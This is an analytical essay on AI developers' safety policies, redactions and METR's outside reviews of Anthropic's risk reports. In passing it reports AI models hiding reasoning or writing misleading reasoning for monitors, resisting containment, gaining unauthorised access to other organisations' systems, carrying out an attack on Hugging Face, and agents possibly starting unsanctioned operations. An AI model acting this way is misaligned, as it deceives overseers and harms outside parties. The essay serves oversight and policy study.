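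Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It offered the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more than 240 pages long and was the company's first for a model it wasn't selling generally.

In Anthropic's tests, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them without human help. Defenders could use the same ability to find and fix flaws, but the company feared that a general release would also speed up attacks. In a footnote to the section on the release decision, the company says the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

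Anthropic had also assessed the model under that policy. It judged the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons to be very low but not negligible, and the risk from new types to be low even if it released the model to everyone. It judged the risk from misalignment to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. It also concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, though with less confidence than for any previous model.

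Six weeks before the announcement, version 3.0 of the policy had dropped all mention of cyberattacks. Earlier versions had listed them as something to keep assessing, though never as a formal risk category. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, note that the company gave no reason for dropping them and suggest it may have come to think such attacks unlikely to be catastrophic. Anthropic's separate framework for its legal duties counts $1 billion of damage from a single incident as catastrophic, but the company didn't cite that framework as the reason for the decision it announced, either.

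On a favourable reading, Anthropic was right to go further than its rule required. No drafter can foresee every danger, and Anthropic behaved better by giving up sales over a new one than it would have by releasing the model because no clause forbade it. Five days before the announcement, Anthropic had also amended the policy to make clear that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, even if the policy didn't require it.

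A less favourable reading is that the policy failed to govern the kind of case people expected it to. Anyone who had studied it in March to predict which model Anthropic would withhold, and why, would have wrongly looked to biology, sabotage and automated research.

Both readings are fair, but the second matters more for judging whether the rule is a credible commitment. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders took the danger seriously in April 2026, but weak evidence of what they or their successors will do next time. No rule had required Anthropic to withhold the model, so none specified what would have to change before it could release a similar one.

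### From selected partners to general sale

The public first learned of the model in March, when Fortune (2026) reported its existence after an accidental data leak. Anthropic had not yet announced it.

Access then widened quickly. In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to around 200, according to 9to5Mac (2026). On 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but Fable 5 hands certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Vetted users could still get Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

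The release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to list its shares, which invites suspicion. But the company had said from the start that broader access would depend on building good enough safeguards, and it did build some and have outsiders attack them before the launch. It had not published a standard for "good enough", however, so it is hard to say whether the safeguards met its original standard or it lowered the standard to fit them.

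The US government then took a stricter view than the company. In June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, and the company blocked everyone to comply (Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls about two weeks later. By then Anthropic had agreed to further steps to limit misuse of Fable 5's cyber abilities, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

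Anthropic has kept the two-track arrangement. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for vetted security teams and life scientists that is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use. The company now withholds a version with fewer safeguards rather than the whole model.

### How specific are the written rules?

One decision by one company can't show how developers behave in general. Some broader studies measure the quality of a company's rules and others measure whether the company keeps them, and a company can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

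In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the quality of twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons that others can check. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51%.

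The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the nuclear industry has had decades to develop its methods. The findings about wording are more useful. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Stelling and colleagues conclude that this vagueness makes it hard to predict what a company will do, or to check afterwards whether it did what it promised.

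They acknowledge that they judged documents, not conduct. A company could score well for a strict rule that it ignores, while another, such as xAI, could score badly for a rule so loose that it would be hard to break.

### Do companies do what they promised?

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including promises to protect model weights and to report on significant new models. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for model weight security was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

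Those zeros are hard to interpret because a company that guards its weights well but never describes how gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed. A low score here may reflect poor security, reasonable secrecy about defences, or a lack of interest in reporting. Wang and colleagues recommend that when companies make a commitment, they also disclose how they meet it, in a form that others can verify.

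At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By METR's count, only twelve companies had published one by December 2025. xAI released a draft before the Paris summit and said it would finish it within three months, but took about six.

The Seoul commitments also included a withholding rule. Companies were to be open about how they carried out their frameworks, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. The public could see that xAI's final framework was late, but nobody could show that a company had struck the wrong balance under this exception.

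The public can see when a system card is missing, but can't always tell whether the company had committed to publishing one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a six-page model card three weeks later, saying the first release had been "experimental". In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was honouring them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August.

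In the Google and OpenAI cases, each company's defence depended on a definition. A developer that decides for itself what counts as a release or a frontier model can promise to report on every frontier release and publish nothing without breaking that promise. California's SB 53 gives developers less room to do this because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and made a rare public admission of lapses. Among other things, it had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make the model look less capable than it was. Anthropic concluded that the lapses had posed minimal risk. It then relaxed the rule, lengthening the interval between tests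 to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The missed deadline was trivial, but the company could report it only because the rule set a specific time limit.

### Is the industry becoming more secretive?

A company can keep every promise and still disclose less to the public each year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for how much they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on users. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024.

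That fall exaggerates the change, because the index had new questions and new companies in 2025. xAI, one of the new companies, scored 14. But companies that had been in the index the year before also scored lower: Amazon dropped 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The new questions could explain some of these losses too. In a few cases, though, a company stopped disclosing something it had previously made public. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

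Developers commonly publish test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often give too little detail about their methods for others to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, so a company can be open despite commercial pressure. However, IBM mostly sells to other businesses, and such companies were consistently more open on the index than those that sell to consumers.

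### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company can also avoid breaking a rule by rewriting it. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. It keeps a public log of the changes, which many developers do not. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification.

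Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the largest change. It removed language describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That language had implied that Anthropic would pause if it lacked those measures. The new version kept Anthropic's existing safeguards but moved the tougher ones planned for future models into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

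Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one careful company does little good if others carry on. The careful company falls behind, loses its ability to do safety research on the best models, and leaves less responsible developers in the lead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that some of the old requirements couldn't be met. They would have required protecting model weights against the best-resourced governments, and the highest level of such security isn't currently possible.

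The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deceive itself, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to stop work. The evidence was often ambiguous enough for staff to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, but more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

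Version 3.0 replaced the pause with risk reports, which also cover internal models, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of dated goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The same revision therefore weakened the company's rule about withholding models and produced much of its current openness about risk.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honour. They also valued the risk reports, since no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They still worried that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" and would now be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that rivals would weaken their own policies without adding anything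 in return.

Zvi was much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that it put nothing in their place that could stop a release. Under the new policy, a developer should make a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but Anthropic itself decides whether its argument is strong. Zvi concluded that readers should treat the document as a plan of action.

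Anthropic did not formally break a promise, because it had always reserved the right to amend the policy and announced the change openly. But many people believed the commitment was binding, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct them. The timing also looks bad, because two weeks before the rewrite Anthropic had said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the old policy's next threshold for AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to publish a case that it had reduced the risks from misalignment to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 abolished the threshold. Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for about a year, so it wasn't a last-minute attempt to avoid that requirement, but it fits the pattern of time inconsistency, as does the government's promise not to build levees.

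Promises about secrecy can be just as short-lived. Anthropic narrowed its employees' right to read the unredacted risk reports about five months after version 3.0 took effect.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic's old promise was always conditional. The first version of its policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version required much less, only that a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

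Other developers have similar clauses.

| Policy | What a rival must do | What the developer may do | What it promises to make known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second version (2024) | Reach a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | Its case to the US government for regulation |
| Anthropic, since version 3.0 | Stay close behind without strong safeguards of its own | Proceed without the delay it would otherwise owe | An account of its reasoning in the risk report |
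| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, but stay more protective than the rival | The fact that it has made an adjustment |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | Offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards | Count this in favour of release | Nothing specific to the public |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest as written. The company must confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that relaxing its own rule won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly admit that it is relaxing the rule, so readers could at least notice the change. Google DeepMind treats the rival's model as one factor in a general judgement, so outsiders may never learn that it changed the decision.

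The case for these clauses is that withholding a model achieves little if an attacker can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. This is often true for a single company, but not for the industry as a whole. If three developers sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would change almost nothing, because attackers would switch to the other two. But if all three withdrew their models, the danger would disappear. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors in this way could lower standards across the industry. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers deciding whether to publish ask what they would want the whole field to decide. Applying the same test to withholding models would avoid this problem.

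Secrecy makes these clauses harder to apply honestly. A developer can't know whether a rival has comparable safeguards without details that the rival probably redacts. When companies withhold these details, competitors can more easily guess that others are careless and relax their own safeguards. A regulator could hold a shared confidential record of safeguards, which would remove the guesswork without giving rivals the details.

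### Who can object?

When a company interprets its own rule, it matters a good deal whether anyone inside it can say no. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, along with the two officers who normally do. The trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses some of the company's directors. Since April 2026 it has also had the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

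Most developers describe weaker checks, or none. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, only Anthropic had documented anything like a dedicated risk executive, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to its leadership, and a board committee that oversees safety.

Employees usually know more than directors. Anthropic lets them report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and in March 2026 it published an updated version of its anti-retaliation rules, which also lets staff ask informally about possible violations. If the problem is a redaction, these channels are more useful than a board's veto, because a board that sees only a summary may not know what is missing. But employees will use them only if they believe it is safe.

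### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, cast doubt on that belief. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story on 1 October, reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In its first statement, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

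The researchers responded in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and made the letter public. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

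OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said the three had breached trust and violated clear policies, but did not identify the information or explain what was wrong with how they had handled it.

The two accounts conflict more on motive than on fact. The researchers could have broken a procedure while trying to make the company safer, and OpenAI could have enforced a genuine rule more harshly because it disliked what they were doing. A company has to be able to punish leaks, or its promise to protect dangerous information means little. But this dispute is about a withholding rule. If Balesni removed what seemed sensitive and OpenAI disagreed about what was sensitive, the case depends on who gets to decide, and OpenAI has not published enough for anyone else to judge.

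The dismissals may matter even if OpenAI was right. The three wrote that they feared the way the company had talked about their departure had already discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Employees who are unsure what they may disclose will probably say less than the rules allow, even to an evaluator the company has invited in. California's whistleblower protection doesn't cover conversations with an outside evaluator. If fewer employees are willing to speak, someone is less likely to expose a wrongful redaction, however many employees can read the full text.

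### Doubts about models that nobody outside can use

Staff who don't trust the internal channels, or have tried them without success, can go to the press. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. In tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

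Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed one recent model's training so that it could improve security. It also said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face supports that point, because unreleased models carried it out.

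The report relies on anonymous sources and doesn't identify the models or the tests, so readers can't match the claims to any threshold in either company's policy. But two dozen is a large number of sources, and neither company denied the debate. The sources' doubts also concern the kind of model that published rules cover least. Anthropic chose to publish a system card for Mythos Preview, but that model had outside users. If either company used its next model only internally, the public would have little to rely on except Anthropic's promise about certain internal models and what employees told journalists.

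## Can an outside reviewer vouch for what the public cannot read?

Worried employees can tell a journalist that a model seems unsafe, but they can't safely publish the test results. A company can instead let an outside reviewer read the confidential material and publish an opinion on whether the company had good reason to withhold it, without revealing what it contains. In theory, a trusted reviewer makes it harder for a developer to pass off a bad result as a legitimate secret. Most of the evidence from practice comes from METR, a non-profit that reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

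### Four questions about a redaction

For the first of these reviews, Anthropic gave METR the full text of a report along with the redacted version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists four questions:

1. Scope: what kinds of information did the company remove, and how much?
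2. Justification: does the reviewer agree with the reasons the company gave publicly?
3. Balance: do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. Materiality: do any of the redactions bear on the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report?

Scope and justification are mostly matters of fact. A reviewer who has read a passage can tell fairly reliably whether it describes a training method. Balance is harder to judge, because the reviewer has to guess what the public would have done with the information, and two honest reviewers could disagree.

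Materiality matters most to readers because it tells them how far they can rely on the public version, but the question is too narrow because it covers only disagreements. If a hidden test result persuades the reviewer that the company is right, the result isn't material to any disagreement, yet a reader who can't see it may have no good reason to be persuaded. METR also reported when its agreement depended on hidden evidence, which the question didn't ask for.

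Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted. Its officers, its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decide which reports qualify. The trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewer Anthropic proposes. The trust is therefore the main check on the company, which would otherwise decide for itself whether it needs a reviewer and choose one.

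### Small redactions and missing evidence

Anthropic argued in a 2025 report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 or Opus 4.1 causing a catastrophe through sabotage. The company removed technical details about how it filters training data, how it trains models, how its models differ and how its internal research was going. METR called the redactions relatively small and agreed that they fell under Anthropic's two stated reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. It judged the balance reasonable.

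METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. Readers couldn't have checked this themselves, because a passage with an unmarked cut looks like any other.

One group of redactions was material. Anthropic had redacted details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, and an estimate of "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It had relied partly on this estimate to show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. METR recommended that the public report summarise the missing information, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared. METR still thought the company was right to withhold the figures. But it said that its agreement about Opus 4.1 depended on redacted information, so readers had to take METR's word on that point.

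In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, which had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and still called the labels appropriate overall. The fifth label was "public safety", and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security". METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic and would not tell the public much about risk. It also thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redactions did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

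The arrangement was probably most useful here. Readers of a redacted report normally can't tell whether a label is accurate, but the reviewer had checked all five labels and found a mistake. The mistake was minor, but reporting it gives readers more reason to believe the reviewer when it reports no major ones.

The same review also shows what the four questions do not cover. METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the private answers changed METR's opinion. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It told METR privately that the experiments behind this result had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected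 faults. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included such information in the report.

A report can even rely heavily on unpublished evidence without containing any redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of Anthropic's February risk report, had no redactions to comment on. But Anthropic's argument in that section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of faster progress. California's SB 53 has the same gap, since it requires developers to explain what they redact but not what they leave out. A better fifth question for reviewers would be whether the company left out anything a reader would need.

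### What "not yet by a factor of 2" concealed

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, dealt with how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The policy sets its threshold for automated research at a doubling in the rate of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI rather than, say, more computing power.

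Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that, in the public version, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less sure in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

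Brinsa also reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate the acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its private estimate of 1.97, but it would have been equally consistent with an estimate of 1.2. At 1.2 the company would have time to prepare before reaching the threshold, while at 1.97, with an uncertain measurement, it may already have passed the threshold. Readers of the public version could not tell which situation the company was in.

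METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by then. METR published the review on 5 November, about twelve weeks after the risk report. That same week, according to Cotra, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share-listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it.

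The difference also affects whether Anthropic needs a reviewer. While the company puts itself at "not yet", it can redact a report heavily without triggering the compulsory review, unless the trust asks for one. The reviewer who found the weakness in the company's wording was there by invitation, and under the policy the company could have issued the same wording without a reviewer.

### The November assessment

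METR published a second document on 5 November, based on much deeper access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They did not try the unreleased models, and Brinsa reports that they didn't ask to.

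METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The public can read these conclusions but not most of the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

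Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. McCandlish defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. This is also a fairly good safety argument, because in Ding's model of safety warnings, evidence that one laboratory is ahead leads its rival to accelerate. But the argument would apply to almost any informative evidence about the pace of research, so it justifies the most secrecy about the very thing Anthropic's own threshold depends on.

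METR's role had also changed. In 2025 and March 2026, it judged the redactions that Anthropic made to its own reports, but in November Anthropic redacted METR's report. Brinsa notes that METR quoted the company's reason without endorsing it. METR also said the result left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers learned that the redactions were material, but no independent party told them whether they were justified or struck a reasonable balance.

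Outsiders could still test the evidence that remained public. METR's main public evidence was a composite of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different choices of method gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. Within days, a reader had redrawn the published chart several ways and found that the data also fitted a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*).

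Readers can criticize a published chart in this way, but nobody can do the same with the redacted evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is a serious loss, because bottlenecks largely determine whether the acceleration will continue.

METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Two reviewers would probably agree on whether a passage contains intellectual property. But when experts who have seen all the evidence can't settle what it means, one team's reading is a weaker substitute for publication, and other readers would be most useful.

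### Who controls the reviewer's text?

Readers also need to know what a reviewer was free to write. Developers have allowed quite different things.

METR withheld some details from its public report on its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Sato, a METR staff member, told a reader who asked that these included longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions that METR asks a company to confirm. Sato said that none of the omissions affected METR's conclusions. METR used a similar checklist with Anthropic that year and published the questions but not the answers.

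Early in 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the agents could plausibly have started small operations of this kind but could not have made them very hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier agreements. They could, however, redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned only the redactions it thought highly relevant to its conclusions.

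Under a rule that METR disclosed, any company could also leave the pilot silently before it approved the use of its information. Each use of the rule would have been a deep secret, so the public can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review of 20 October 2026 under an older agreement that gave Anthropic a veto. Anthropic didn't use it, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion while the company checked the text. But they had only the internal risk report to work from, and they called their review relatively lightweight. The unused veto is reassuring about that review but less so about the arrangement, because readers would never have learned of a review that Anthropic had blocked.

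METR set out new terms on 14 October. In its November documents, METR explains that these terms gave it the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. The second right is broader than the 2025 materiality question because it covers findings that support the company as well as disagreements.

The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. The team had six members, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). They could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company supplied computers and desks. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

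| METR's work | Could the company block publication? | What could it redact? | What could METR tell readers about redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, early 2026 | No, but it could leave silently beforehand | Non-public information about itself | Those METR thought highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Yes | Any part of the review | That Anthropic had made none |
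| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, 5 November 2026 | No | Any non-public information | That Anthropic had made them, and which findings depended on them |

Giving up the veto was progress, because a company can no longer suppress a conclusion it dislikes. But the assessment with the best access and no veto was also the most heavily redacted. As reviewers get more access, more of what they find is confidential, so their reports may often be harder for readers to check.

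Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep a pledge worded that way by hiring an evaluator who published nothing. The pledge would give the public more assurance if it also covered who chooses the evaluator, what the evaluator may see and whether the company can edit the result.

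Some outside reviewers at other companies already do more than read documents. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise, published in October 2026, in which one METR employee and one from the research organisation Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March. A reviewer who attacks a safeguard doesn't have to rely on the company's description of it, and can report that it failed without publishing how.

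### Has trust only moved to the reviewer?

A sceptic could say that the public still has to rely on trust. It used to take Anthropic's word and now takes METR's, and it can't check either.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra makes the related argument that AI companies give auditors nothing definite to audit, though people who talk about "auditing" them assume otherwise. An accountant can compare a company's books with established standards, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that somebody could cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra concludes that the field can't develop safety standards while it has to rely on opaque judgement. On this view, secrecy also slows the science that would make a reviewer's opinion more useful.

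The objection is strong against the November assessment but weaker against the March 2026 review, because how much to trust a reviewer depends on what it is vouching for. In March, METR vouched for a few definite things, such as the number of redactions and the accuracy of their labels, and the hidden passages had little influence on its conclusions. In November, it asked readers to accept an estimate based largely on evidence they couldn't see.

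Shifting trust from a developer to an outside reviewer can be worthwhile in itself if the reviewer has less reason to mislead. Anthropic wants to sell its models and its shares. METR took no payment for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. In August it reported raising around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need developers' fees to survive.

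METR wrote after the pilot that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies, and that this had affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A commenter on the report wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but an organisation that exists to study frontier models will always depend on whoever can give it access to them.

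This reluctance could make a reviewer's approval much less informative. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a report contains an improper redaction, and that the reviewer never objects to a proper one. If the reviewer would object to 80% of improper redactions, a review with no objections lowers the chance to about 5% (0.04 ÷ 0.84). If a more reluctant reviewer would object to only 30%, the chance falls only to about 15% (0.14 ÷ 0.94). In both cases, an objection would mean that the report contains an improper redaction. Readers should therefore take METR's criticisms, such as its complaint about "less than two", more seriously than its approval.

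Reviewers can also change what a company does before they publish anything. METR's draft review in 2025 raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version had three significant and nine minor issues, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the others. In another case, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026, staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

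Anthropic's staff looked again because someone else was going to read the files. This didn't require METR to find the fourth incident itself or to be especially trustworthy. The public also benefited, because it learned of an incident that no redaction mark could have revealed.

### Choosing reviewers and limiting what they can say

A company that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one, or stop inviting a strict one. The trust's approval helps, but its members can approve only the names they are given. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. More reviewers would make the public less dependent on METR. They would also give the company more choice about whom to ask, unless the trust or a regulator assigned the work. Another safeguard would be to appoint a reviewer for several reports in advance,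 so that it wouldn't lose the second by giving an unfavourable opinion on the first.

Confidentiality terms reduce the number of people who can correct a reviewer's mistakes. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy inside the organisation. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted November assessment and had to judge Anthropic's position from the public text. METR's assurance about redacted evidence may therefore come from only a handful of its staff. It helped that METR disclosed a split within that group. Brinsa reports that most but not all of the team accepted the estimate of two.

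These precautions are reasonable. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and attackers later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Every extra reviewer is another place secrets could leak from. Two or three teams with different employers would probably catch most of the errors one team misses, without spreading the material very far.

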